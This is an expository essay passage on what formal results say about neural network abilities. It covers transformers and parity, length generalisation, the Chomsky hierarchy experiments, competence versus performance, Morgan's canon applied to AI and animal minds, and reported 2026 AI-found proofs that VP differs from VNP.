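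Chiang and Cholak then trained transformers with the same number of layers and the same position vectors, but none learned parity in any of the many settings they tried. One weight in the hand-built network shows why its solution is hard to find. It helps compute the number of 1s, and its correct value is 1. If it is 2% too large, the network treats 50 ones as 51 and gives the wrong answer, but treats 100 ones as 102 and happens to be right. The error therefore rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, so training, which makes small changes that reduce the error, has no steady slope to follow.

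Later researchers built more realistic transformers for parity. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, used three layers and position vectors that do not depend on the string's length. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, used four layers with ordinary softmax attention and no layer normalisation, and their design also works with the masking used in language models. They also proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity. All these designs need precision that grows with the input length, because fixed-precision transformers cannot compute parity at every length.

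### Sensitivity and sharp solutions

Parity is unusual because flipping any single bit changes the answer. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Its average sensitivity is the average of this number over all inputs of the same length.

| Function | Average sensitivity, 3 bits | Average sensitivity, 101 bits |
|---|---|---|
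| Parity: is the number of 1s odd? | 3 | 101 |
| Majority: are more than half the bits 1s? | 1.5 | About 8 |
| First bit: does the string begin with 1? | 1 | 1 |

Majority is less sensitive than parity because changing a single bit matters only when the vote is close. The proof that a one-layer transformer cannot compute parity uses average sensitivity. In such a transformer, it can grow only a little faster than the square root of the input length, while parity's grows in proportion to the length.

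Deeper transformers can be sensitive enough, but Hahn and Rofin proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that if a transformer's average sensitivity grows in proportion to the input length, even tiny random changes to its weights will substantially change its answers on sufficiently long strings. Attention takes averages, so one bit in a long string normally has little influence. To compute parity, the network must use large weights or layer normalisation to magnify that influence until flipping one bit reverses the answer. Longer strings need more magnification.

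The weight settings that solve parity are isolated, and the error rises steeply around them, so training can easily miss them. A network whose weights end up slightly off an exact solution may still be right on short strings and wrong on long ones.

Hahn and Rofin tested this by training each transformer on strings of a single length, from 4 to 30 bits. Many of the networks learned parity at the length they were trained on, but small changes in the weights altered their answers more as the strings got longer. For majority and two other less sensitive functions, the effect was far smaller and hardly grew with length.

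The problem largely disappears if the transformer can write a chain of thought. It can then record after each bit whether the count is odd or even, and each new entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin found that such solutions stayed stable even for strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes the solutions on very long inputs and does not describe how training proceeds. Low sensitivity does not guarantee length generalisation either. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers to report the first bit, which has the lowest sensitivity in the table. After training on strings of 10 bits, the networks did hardly better than guessing on strings of 1,000, because the extra positions diluted the attention on the first one. Multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the input length solved the problem.

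### Twenty thousand networks and the Chomsky hierarchy

In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) included parity among 15 tasks in a much larger experiment. They trained 20,910 networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Two other studies did not test new lengths. Voudouris and colleagues compared three kinds of network using only strings of 12 letters. Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior*, trained and tested small networks on strings of at most 12 letters.

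Most of the tasks required networks to transform a string or calculate something from it, for example by reversing it or adding two binary numbers. Delétang and colleagues assigned each task to a Chomsky level by the kind of automaton that could perform it. They compared simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to recurrent networks with an added stack or tape. The table counts a task as solved if the best run got at least 90% of the output symbols right on the longer strings.

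| Network | Regular tasks solved, of 4 | Context-free tasks solved, of 4 | Context-sensitive tasks solved, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recurrent with a stack | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Recurrent with a tape | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Transformer | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first three rows roughly follow the hierarchy. Each improvement in memory let the networks solve tasks at a higher level, though not every task at that level. Binary multiplication, for instance, takes more steps than any of these networks could perform.

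The LSTM and the transformer did not follow the hierarchy's order. The transformer scored 52% on parity, where guessing gives 50%, and failed two other regular tasks. But it scored 92% on sorting strings of five possible digits, which is a context-sensitive task. The LSTM scored 99% on sorting but only 61% on reversing a string, which is a context-free task. Sorting these strings only requires counting each digit, which both networks can do. The network with a tape had the most flexible memory but scored 71% on sorting.

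Circuit depth does not explain the transformer's results either, because parity and sorting are both in TC0 but outside AC0.

The averages were also much lower than the best scores. The network with a tape added binary numbers perfectly in its best run but averaged 74%. The transformer averaged only 36% on sorting. The best run is a reasonable way to test whether training can find a solution, but not how often it will.

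Delétang and colleagues suspected that the transformers failed partly because longer strings produced position vectors unlike any in training. They tried five options for position encoding, including no encoding at all, but none solved the problem. They acknowledged that a network can fail to learn a task even when some choice of weights would solve it, and the hand-built transformers for parity confirm this.

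These results are now mainly of historical interest for judging what AI systems can do. The transformers were tiny by current standards and had to answer without a chain of thought, whereas a current language model can write out a running count or run a program. In later tests, transformers have still had difficulty with parity in a single pass. In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi and colleagues (2024) trained networks to accept or reject strings directly. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among the evidence that transformers do not generalise to longer strings on parity.

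### Shortcuts that fail at new lengths

A network can be right at every length in its training data without having learned a rule that works at other lengths. For parity on strings of up to 40 bits, it could count the 1s and look up the answer in a table that covers counts from 0 to 40 but has no entry for 41.

In 2023 Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied how transformers imitate automata. A transformer with few layers cannot take one step per symbol, so it needs a shortcut, a computation that reaches the automaton's final state in fewer steps. With enough layers, some shortcuts are exact, such as combining swaps of cups in pairs. But Liu and colleagues found that the shortcuts transformers learn in training can fail on longer strings even when they give correct answers on familiar kinds of strings.

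Delétang and colleagues found an example when they inspected a transformer trained on another regular task. The input was a series of moves around a ring of five places, and the network had to report the final place. It scored 62%, where guessing gives 20%. Counting the forward and backward moves would give the final place, but attention takes averages, so the network had learned the fraction of each kind of move instead. One extra forward move changes that fraction by 1/40 in a string of 40 moves, but by only 1/400 in a string of 400. On long strings, the values for different places were so close that the network could no longer tell them apart.

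The length of the training strings can determine which kind of solution a network finds. Recurrent networks with a stack learned to reverse long strings after training on a wide enough range of lengths, but failed when all the training strings were shorter than ten symbols. Delétang and colleagues suggest that the networks that failed had in effect memorised a lookup table.

### Predicting which tasks will generalise

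Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a transformer will generalise to longer inputs if the task has a short program in RASP-L, a programming language whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Xinting Huang and colleagues made this more precise in 2025 with a related language, C-RASP. They proved that, under an idealised learning procedure, transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express.

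A C-RASP program can count how many positions so far meet some condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare the results. For example, it can recognise A^n B^n by checking that there are as many A's as B's and that no B comes before an A. The same program works at every length. Adding similar checks for a third letter gives a program for A^n B^n C^n. But no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length, because C-RASP has no general way to test whether a count is odd. This theory therefore also ranks parity, a regular language, as harder to express than some context-sensitive languages, such as A^n B^n C^n.

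Huang and colleagues' theorem guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, even with three billion parameters. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones.

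Yang and colleagues proved that no general formula can supply a sufficient training length. Suppose a formula took the size of a C-RASP program and gave a length such that any two programs of that size that agree on all strings up to that length agree on every string. One could then tell whether a program accepts any string at all by comparing it with a program that accepts none. But a C-RASP program can encode an equation so that it accepts a string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. The formula would therefore provide a way to decide whether any such equation has a solution, and mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. The result holds even for transformers with two layers.

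The theorem assumes precision that grows with the input. For fixed-precision transformers, Yang and colleagues found a training length that is always enough, but it grows exponentially with program size, and some programs require training strings that long.

Zetzsche and colleagues used this kind of analysis to explain an apparent counterexample. C-RASP can express parity on strings with at most 50 A's by listing the possible counts, yet transformers fail to generalise on this task. Their upper bound on the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with the maximum number of A's. For the simpler question of whether a string has more than 50 A's, the bound grows only polynomially, and transformers generalised much better in their experiments. The bounds fit this difference in difficulty, but because they are only upper bounds, they do not prove that parity needs so many examples.

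*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) studies the trade-off between training on longer strings and training on more strings. Its theory gives a threshold length below which some differences between rules may not appear in any training string. Just above the threshold, these differences can appear but are extremely rare. With two symbols and a threshold of 20, the guarantee for 20-symbol strings requires about a million times as many examples as it would if every string were informative, while for 40-symbol strings it requires less than twice as many. In the experiments, lengthening the training strings sometimes improved accuracy more than adding new strings with the same total number of tokens.

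### What a theorem implies about one network

An upper bound on what an architecture can compute applies to every network with that architecture. For example, if a theorem shows that no fixed-precision transformer can compute parity at every length, then training cannot produce one that does. Researchers can therefore use an upper bound to reject a claim that a particular network has some ability, as long as the network meets the theorem's assumptions.

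A construction proves only that some weights would work. Chiang and Cholak chose the weights that make their network compute parity. A trained network with the same number of layers may have entirely different weights, so their theorem gives no reason to think that it can compute parity too. A construction does refute the claim that an architecture makes an ability impossible. It can therefore remove an objection to crediting a trained network with that ability, but it is not positive evidence that the network has it.

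Upper bounds like the TC0 theorem rule out only exact answers at every length in a single pass. Kolaitis and Sengupta observe that most results for transformers without a chain of thought are upper bounds, so for a single pass, the theory is better suited to ruling out abilities than to establishing them.

Results about training go beyond what a network can express and indicate what it is likely to learn, but they don't settle what a particular network does. Hahn and Rofin's theorem makes it unlikely that an ordinary trained transformer has learned parity for all lengths, and the C-RASP results make it more likely that one has learned majority.

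Crediting a particular network with learning a rule requires evidence about that network. Delétang and colleagues had good evidence for a simple recurrent network trained on parity. It was right on strings of up to 500 symbols, more than ten times as long as those in training. Its internal states also formed four clusters, one for each combination of the parity so far and the last symbol read, so it seemed to work like a small automaton. A large enough lookup table could also handle strings of that length, but the length results and the clusters together make it much more plausible that the network learned a compact rule.

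### Competence, performance and capability

In *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) adapt linguists' distinction between competence and performance to language models without assuming that the models know anything. They define performance as how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

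On this account, a model may fail a test of an ability it has, for at least three reasons:

- **The test makes extra demands.** Language models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they assign to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence than when researchers ask them which sentence is better.
- **The model has too little room to compute.** In one experiment, transformers could tell whether any three numbers in a list added up to zero if they first wrote a row of dots, but not if they had to answer at once.
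- **Another process interferes.** A network that has learned a general method for an addition task may still make errors because answers it memorised earlier in training compete with the method.

Unequal testing conditions can also distort comparisons between models and people. One study found that people did better than language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had faced.

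Millière and Rathkopf also argue that a model can be competent without using a human method. A person might compute parity by switching between "odd" and "even" at each 1, whereas Chiang and Cholak's transformer marks a position and checks its number. Both methods are general, so the difference doesn't count against the transformer's competence. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not handle new cases.

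The definition of competence depends heavily on which conditions count as ideal. Giving a model a clearer question or more room to write does not change its weights. If ideal conditions also included any amount of further training, a randomly initialised network could count as competent at whatever training might teach it, and the distinction between expressive and learned capacity would largely disappear. Researchers should therefore hold a network's weights fixed when attributing competence to it.

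The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed a related account in 2024. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". A language model might count as trying when it responds to a prompt that makes the task clear. The trying condition excludes failures in which the model was effectively doing something else, and the reliability condition excludes lucky successes.

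Reliability also has to be defined over a range of inputs. A transformer that answers correctly on every string of up to 40 bits has the capability to compute parity at those lengths, even if it uses a shortcut. If it fails at 41 bits even with the best available prompt, it lacks the more general capability, although other weights in the same architecture would provide it.

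## Three answers to whether the orderings rank higher faculties

A theorem about an architecture can't establish that a particular trained network computes parity, so it can't establish that the network reasons either. A researcher with two rival explanations of the network's behaviour might still hope to use a formal ordering to determine which is lower. Three positions are possible. On the replacement view, a formal ordering can replace Morgan's psychological scale. On the limits view, the orderings exclude some explanations but do not rank the rest. On the evidence view, researchers need no scale, because they should accept whichever explanation the evidence supports best.

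### The replacement view

A formal ordering is attractive because people can settle disputes about it. Psychologists define "simpler process" in conflicting ways, but two mathematicians who disagree about whether a language is regular can look for a proof. The formal definitions also give human abilities no special place. Some of the results, such as the boundary between four cups and five, are so odd psychologically that human vanity cannot plausibly explain them.

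Asoulin (2019), in *Phrase structure grammars as indicative of uniquely human thoughts*, defends a bold version of this view, in which a grammar's level marks a kind of thought. Asoulin starts from sentences like "The agent saw the man with the binoculars", where either the agent used the binoculars or the man had them. Each meaning has its own grammatical structure, so a listener must be able to build both structures to understand both meanings. Asoulin argues that the computations that build such structures also make a certain range of human thoughts possible. On this account, a system limited to finite-state grammars can't have those thoughts, though it may have others, while a system that can interpret richer grammars can have them.

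The evidence from animals is too weak to support this argument, because Asoulin relies on the tamarin experiment, which a finite-state strategy would have been enough to pass. Asoulin also says that the Chomsky hierarchy concerns strong generative capacity, but the hierarchy's levels depend only on which strings a system accepts.

Even a system that builds the right structures may not think. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, builds a nested structure for every line it reads. Its strong generative capacity is well above the finite-state level, but nobody credits it with human thoughts. Asoulin could reply that the structures must combine concepts, which a compiler lacks. That is reasonable, but then the difference comes from having concepts rather than from the level of the grammar. The negative half of the argument is stronger, because if a thought depends on a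 certain structure, a system that can't build the structure can't have the thought.

### The limits view

Proofs of impossibility apply to a system whatever its mechanism, and using them requires no theory of what minds are. Suppose a transformer with 80 layers uses a single token to answer a question about a game. A researcher suggests that the model imagined the next 10,000 moves one after another, each depending on the one before. It can't have done so, because a single pass has far too few sequential steps. The model may have found a shortcut, but the researcher has to withdraw the original explanation.

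Defenders of this view stop there because classes sort problems, while faculties belong to systems. A person can use reasoning to add two numbers, follow five cups or plan a chess game, and these problems belong to different classes. Neither the easiest nor the hardest problem that reasoning can solve gives it a useful place. Ranking it by the easiest would put it at the bottom of every scale, and ranking it by the hardest would put a patient reasoner with unlimited paper level with a Turing machine, and so with Rule 110.

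The drawback of this caution is that the limits seldom bear on the disputes psychologists have. Both computer models of food-hoarding birds run easily on an ordinary computer, and so would most rival accounts of a chimpanzee or a chatbot. Morgan meant his canon for cases in which a higher and a lower explanation are both possible.

### The evidence view

In *Against Morgan's Canon*, Fitzpatrick argues that researchers should drop the canon altogether. He finds four versions in use, which differ on what a researcher should do when a lower and a higher explanation both fit the data.

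| Version | What the researcher does | Fitzpatrick's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive | Rejects every explanation that mentions thoughts, beliefs or other mental states | Whether animals have such states is an empirical question |
| Conservative | Accepts the lower explanation, at least for now | The data give no reason to accept it |
| Restraining | Withholds belief from the higher explanation until the lower one is excluded | Lower explanations can be wrong too, yet face no such test |
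| Cautionary | Remembers past mistakes, without following any specific rule | The warning covers only one kind of mistake |

Morgan wavered between the conservative and restraining versions. In some passages he accepted the lower explanation, and in others he only refused to assume the higher one.

Fitzpatrick thinks the conservative version does damage. He uses the term "armchair denialism" for inventing a lower explanation of a result and then concluding that the animal lacks the higher capacity. His example is Karl von Frisch's work on honeybees. Von Frisch suspected that bees tell each other where food is, but he needed decades to establish it. Throughout that time he could have accepted a simpler explanation, that bees just followed the scent of returning foragers. Fitzpatrick suspects that if von Frisch had done so at the start, the dance language might have gone undiscovered.

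Fitzpatrick recommends replacing the canon with a rule he calls Evidentialism, which he first proposed in 2008. Under this rule, researchers should not endorse one cognitive process as the explanation of a behaviour if the evidence gives them no reason to prefer it to another, "whether this be lower or higher". They may remain undecided. Evidence here includes background knowledge, so Fitzpatrick accepts that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for metacognition, the ability to think about one's own mental states. He objects only to turning such judgments into a general preference for lower processes.

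The rule applies to arguments about language models. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, criticise people who dismiss a model as "just a next-token predictor" without naming the capacity it lacks. They point out that by the same reasoning humans are "just next-child producers", since natural selection rewards reproduction, yet a simple objective can produce a complicated system. They leave open whether language models have cognition and ask critics to judge people and models, including their mistakes, by the same standards. They emphasise observable performance, but Block's lookup table would also perform well, so the evidence has to include how a system arrives at its answers.

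In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, Buckner would keep the canon and add a second principle to balance it. David Hume held that if people and animals share a mental operation, philosophers should explain it the same way in both. Buckner revives this rule to counter what he calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging animals against an exaggerated picture of human performance. In the research on A^n B^n, for example, people given strings of syllables often just count, so comparing a monkey with a person who hears nested phrases in them would exaggerate what people do. Fitzpatrick wants a single rule that treats all errors alike, rather than two opposing biases.

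Evidence alone can't settle which explanation is right, because some lookup table always fits whatever a subject has done. Fitzpatrick asks researchers to judge the balance of plausibility, not to exclude every rival, and that judgment has to draw on some view of which explanations were likely beforehand. Halina, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a modest use of the canon along these lines. If researchers already know that a species learns by association, they should rule out an associative explanation before crediting the species with causal learning. The lower explanation gets priority because they have independent evidence that the species has that process, a reason Fitzpatrick could accept.

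The evidence also doesn't determine how much evidence is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Birch's proposal that animal welfare scientists should set the standard of evidence by weighing the harm each kind of mistake would do. A legislator who has to decide this year whether to protect a species can't stay undecided as Fitzpatrick recommends. This is a reason to act on a possibility, but it doesn't support ranking faculties.

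### Morgan's argument and systems that did not evolve

Most philosophers regard Morgan's own argument for the canon as fatally flawed. Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. They say the argument rests on two of his assumptions: an organism with a higher faculty must also have a lower one, and a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new adaptive advantage. Their main aim is to place the argument in Morgan's larger framework, and they do not set out to defend the canon itself.

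Both assumptions are necessary. Suppose that 40 species in a group of 100 have some lower faculty. If every species with the higher faculty also has the lower one, at most 40 species can have the higher. But the choice is between species that have only the lower faculty and species that have both, and the first assumption alone would allow 35 of the 40 to have both. The assumption about advantage is needed to choose between them. If the lower faculty already produces the behaviour, the higher one would add nothing to it, so the behaviour gives no reason to think that natural selection ever favoured the higher faculty.

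The assumption that higher faculties come with lower ones fails for neural networks, at least if formal classes define the levels. In the large training study by Delétang and colleagues, transformers learned to sort digits, a context-sensitive task, but failed at parity, which is regular. Some abilities do include others, but researchers have to establish this case by case. For example, a hybrid network must be able to follow swaps to look up an item at a position that those swaps have changed.

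The assumption about advantage has a closer counterpart in network training, which would do little to preserve an ability that never reduced the network's errors. But a language model trains on widely varied text, so an ability that one test does not require may have helped it predict something else, and the model will still have that ability during the test. Animals face varied problems too, which is presumably why Morgan allowed researchers to appeal to a higher faculty when they had independent evidence for it.

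A more serious difficulty is that, if saving resources counts as an advantage, a higher process can take over work that a lower one was already doing well. The fact that a lower process would have sufficed is then poor evidence that the higher one is absent. Researchers have trained small networks on addition tasks and found that a network may first memorise all the training answers and only later develop a general method. The method couldn't improve on the memorised answers, which were already correct, but it could produce them with smaller weights, which a common training rule called weight decay favours. Barron and colleagues describe something similar in brains, where a new architecture spreads by doing an old job with fewer resources.

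Part of Morgan's reasoning still holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Adrian Currie reads the canon as a preference for traits that are ancient and evolve easily, whether or not they are simple. The nearest equivalent for networks would be a preference for abilities they learn easily in training, but those depend on the network's design. Suppose a network computes parity correctly on every string of up to 40 bits. A simple recurrent network that does this has quite likely learned the two-state rule, while a transformer answering in one pass is more likely to have learned a shortcut that fails on longer strings. The task and the record are the same in both cases, so a formal ranking of the task could not distinguish between them.

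### Trying to place an understanding of other minds

Theorists have not agreed where causal reasoning, metacognition or the understanding of other minds belong on any of the orderings, though trying to place them is worthwhile. In a standard test of whether children understand false beliefs, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it.

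To turn this into a formal problem, let a story be a string of events of any length. Sally and Anne come and go, and the marble moves between the basket and the box. Assume that both see the marble's first position, that people in the room see who else is there, and that anyone who is away supposes that nothing has changed. A machine can then answer every question about who thinks what by keeping six facts up to date:

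- where the marble is;
- where Sally last saw it go;
- where Anne last saw it go;
- where it went the last time both were watching;
- whether Sally is in the room;
- whether Anne is in the room.

Each fact has two possible values, so the machine needs at most 2^6, or 64, states. Questions about beliefs about beliefs require no more states, because their answers depend on the last move that Sally and Anne both watched. This is true of where Sally thinks that Anne thinks the marble is, and of longer questions, such as where Sally thinks that Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is. The whole test is therefore regular when the cast and the set of hiding places are fixed.

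Its place among the circuit classes depends on how the story describes the moves.

| Version of the task | Place on the orderings |
|---|---|
| Each event names the marble's new hiding place | Regular, and in AC0 |
| Each event says only that the marble moves to the other hiding place | Regular, and in TC0 but not AC0 |
| The marble is under one of five cups, which people swap | Regular, and complete for NC1 |
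| Find actions that will leave each person knowing exactly what a planner wants them to know, in any situation | Beyond any algorithm |

In the first version, a circuit only has to find the latest move that the right people watched. In the second, it has to compute whether the number of moves was odd, which is the parity problem. The third contains the cup game. Sally's mind is equally hard to understand in all three versions, and the complexity class changes only because the marble gets harder to track.

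The last row concerns a broader version of the faculty. A planner might want Anne to know where the marble is without Sally finding out that Anne knows. Thomas Bolander and Mikkel Birkegaard Andersen proved in 2011 that no algorithm can decide, for every such problem with several people, whether a suitable plan exists. Understanding other minds therefore belongs either near the bottom of the circuit scale or among the problems no computer can solve in general, depending on how a theorist defines it.

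The 64-state machine may represent what Sally believes, or it may follow a rule that people search where they last saw a thing go. The two descriptions give the same answers to every story, so they belong to the same class. Researchers who study chimpanzees have been divided over the same question. Michael Tomasello and Josep Call accepted that either explanation could account for the data, but they preferred theory of mind because it unified the results, whereas the alternative needed a new behavioural rule for each experiment.

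Better experiments can distinguish between such explanations. Suppose a chimpanzee has worn two blindfolds, one of which looks solid but is easy to see through. If it then expects a person wearing that blindfold to see, it is using its own experience of seeing, since a rule about uncovered eyes would predict the opposite. Alex Taylor and colleagues recommend looking for a pattern of errors, limits and biases instead of simple success. Fitzpatrick asks for this kind of evidence, which a formal class does not provide.

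Causal understanding is no easier to place in the orderings. Tobias Starzak and Russell Gray divide it into the kinds of causal information an animal can pick up, the sources it can learn from, how it combines them and how flexibly it uses the result. None of these corresponds to a type of memory or a depth of circuit. In experiments on metacognition, an animal may decline a trial it is likely to get wrong, which a device could do by comparing one number with a threshold. A stricter definition of metacognition might require a system to represent itself, but any general-purpose programming language can express a short program that prints its own code.

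A defender of the replacement view could answer that everyday concepts often change when scientists make them precise. Physicists replaced "hot" with temperature, and psychologists might one day replace "understanding other minds" with an exact task. That is possible, but temperature was a good replacement because different thermometers agree and because it predicts which way heat will flow. The versions of the marble task don't agree with one another, so choosing one would decide by stipulation which faculty is higher.

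### The argument from unchanged class

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P differs from NP. The proofs concern the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is *ad* + *bc*, while the more familiar determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Circuits that add and multiply can compute the determinant of an n × n grid with polynomially many gates, but the companies' AI models proved that the permanent needs more than that. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that theorists had regarded the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

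Neither company has disclosed the architecture of the model that found its proof. If both models are transformers that write a chain of thought, the following argument applies to them:

1. Under the usual idealisations, transformers with chains of thought of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems in P.
2. This result concerns the architecture, so it applies equally to the far weaker transformers of earlier years, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which often failed at simple arithmetic.
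3. The new models and the old ones therefore share a formal class, and nearly all the difference in ability between them lies within it.

The two designs also fall in the same class under other idealisations. Both are finite-state automata if the context window and precision are fixed, and both are Turing complete if they have unlimited external memory and suitable software.

The argument depends less on the undisclosed details than it may seem to. The models might contain recurrent layers or repeat some of their layers, which could put a single pass in a higher complexity class. The whole computation still takes polynomial time if each pass does and the model writes polynomially many tokens. Leaving aside any random choices, the system then solves only problems in P.

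Proving that VP differs from VNP has no useful place on the scale, because it is a single task and complexity classes sort problems with infinitely many instances. A program that only prints Anthropic's paper also outputs a correct proof, with hardly any computation. The proof was impressive because a system found it without having a copy to work from.

Theorists have a good reply, which is that a class was only meant to mark what is possible. Those who proved that transformers can solve the problems in P were not claiming that all transformers are equally able. The shared class is still informative, because it refutes any claim from 2019 that the transformer design ruled out hard mathematics in principle, provided the new models use that design.

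The reply defends the theorems only by giving up the replacement view. Morgan's canon is about achievement. The visitor who watched his dog lift the latch wanted to know which faculty the dog had used, and a list of everything some dog might do would not have helped. If class marks possibility, researchers can use it to rule out explanations, as the limits view holds.

A finer formal scale captures part of the difference. Newer models can have more layers and write longer chains of thought, and longer chains provably let a model solve more problems. Users can also adjust a single model's effort setting. Aaronson quotes the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who used two high effort settings of GPT-6.2 Astra to find a faster algorithm for connecting all the points in a network with the lowest total link weight. They credit the model with the main ideas.

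Orderings based on architecture or resources still leave out what training adds. A network has the same layers, precision and context window before and after training, and a developer can allow it the same number of tokens in both cases. Before training it produces gibberish, and afterwards it may prove theorems. Every such ordering ranks the two versions equally, so the developer has to look at what each one does, and how, to tell them apart.
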